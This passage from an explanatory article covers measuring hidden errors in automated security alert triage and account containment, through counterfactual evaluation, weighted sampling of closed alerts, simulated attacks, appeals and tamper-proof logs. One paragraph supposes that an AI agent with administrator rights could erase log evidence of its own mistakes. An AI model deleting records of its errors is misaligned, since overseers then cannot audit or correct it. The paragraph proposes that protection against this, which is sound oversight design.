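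| | In the records | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders contained | 95 | 88 |
| Legitimate accounts disabled | 5 | 12 |
| Attacks dismissed | 2 | 40 |
| Share of attacks missed | 2% (2 of 97) | 31% (40 of 128) |

If the company trained its next model on these records, the model would learn to classify the other 38 attacks as harmless. Containment leaves somewhat better evidence than a bail decision, since investigators can search a disabled account's history for signs of theft. But they have to choose to look, and they seem to have little reason to reopen a case recorded as a success.

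### How to find the hidden errors

A direct remedy for payment companies is to let through some of the payments that a model would block. Manapat proposed doing this for a random 5% of them in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe. In his invented example, the model wants to block 100,000 payments, the company lets 5,000 through, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that the model wanted to block, so the model is catching about 80,000 frauds. If another 10,000 frauds scored too low to be blocked, the model catches 89% of all fraud.

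A SOC can't copy this for containment. Leaving five of the 100 accounts active would let about four real intruders continue, at a cost of up to $500,000 each in the earlier example, and the SOC would learn very little from five cases. It can instead fully investigate a random sample of the accounts it has disabled, whether or not anyone complained.

Sampling closed alerts is safer, because a review costs only an analyst's time. Manapat recommends sampling more where the model is uncertain and then weighting each case by how likely it was to be chosen. Suppose 400 of the retailer's 20,000 closed alerts concern administrators. Analysts review half of those and 5% of the rest, which takes 197 hours a year at ten minutes each. They find three missed attacks among the administrator alerts and two among the others. The estimated total is

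3 ÷ 0.5 + 2 ÷ 0.05 = 6 + 40 = 46

Without the weights, the retailer would conclude that most missed attacks concern administrators, when most probably don't. The estimate of 40 is rough, because two finds are consistent with about 5 to 145 missed attacks. But even the low end is higher than the two in the records.

A team can test the software with simulated activity, because it knows in advance which activity is an attack. It can imitate an intruder and count how often the software detects the attack. It should also imitate harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as the new backup, and count how often the software wrongly contains it. These tests cover only what the team thinks of. Canale's pipeline missed most attacks of the types he added after tuning his rules, so a team that reuses familiar attacks will overestimate how well its software detects intruders.

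An easy appeals process reveals mistakes that the software can't recognise and gets people back to work sooner. People can't appeal through a disabled account, so they need another route, such as a phone number. An intruder may call that number too, so staff must confirm the caller's identity without relying on the disabled account. Automated programs can't appeal for themselves, so each needs a named owner who receives a message when the software cuts it off.

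All of these remedies depend on logs that the agent can't alter. The log should contain the records the agent read, the action it requested, the policy decision and the state before and after the action, as well as the agent's own explanation. Barbieri and colleagues keep the agents' queries and publish a digital fingerprint of each trial's record, which would no longer match the file if anyone changed it. A company should store its logs in a separate account where the agent can't delete them, since an agent with administrator rights could otherwise erase evidence of its mistakes while cleaning up.

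Adjusting the software safely based on the results of these checks is an unsolved problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, found no formal, auditable way to use outcomes to update detection without gradually suppressing real alerts or letting attackers create blind spots. Until there is one, the retailer could give each new exclusion an owner and an expiry date, so that one mistaken block doesn't leave the payment service exempt for years.
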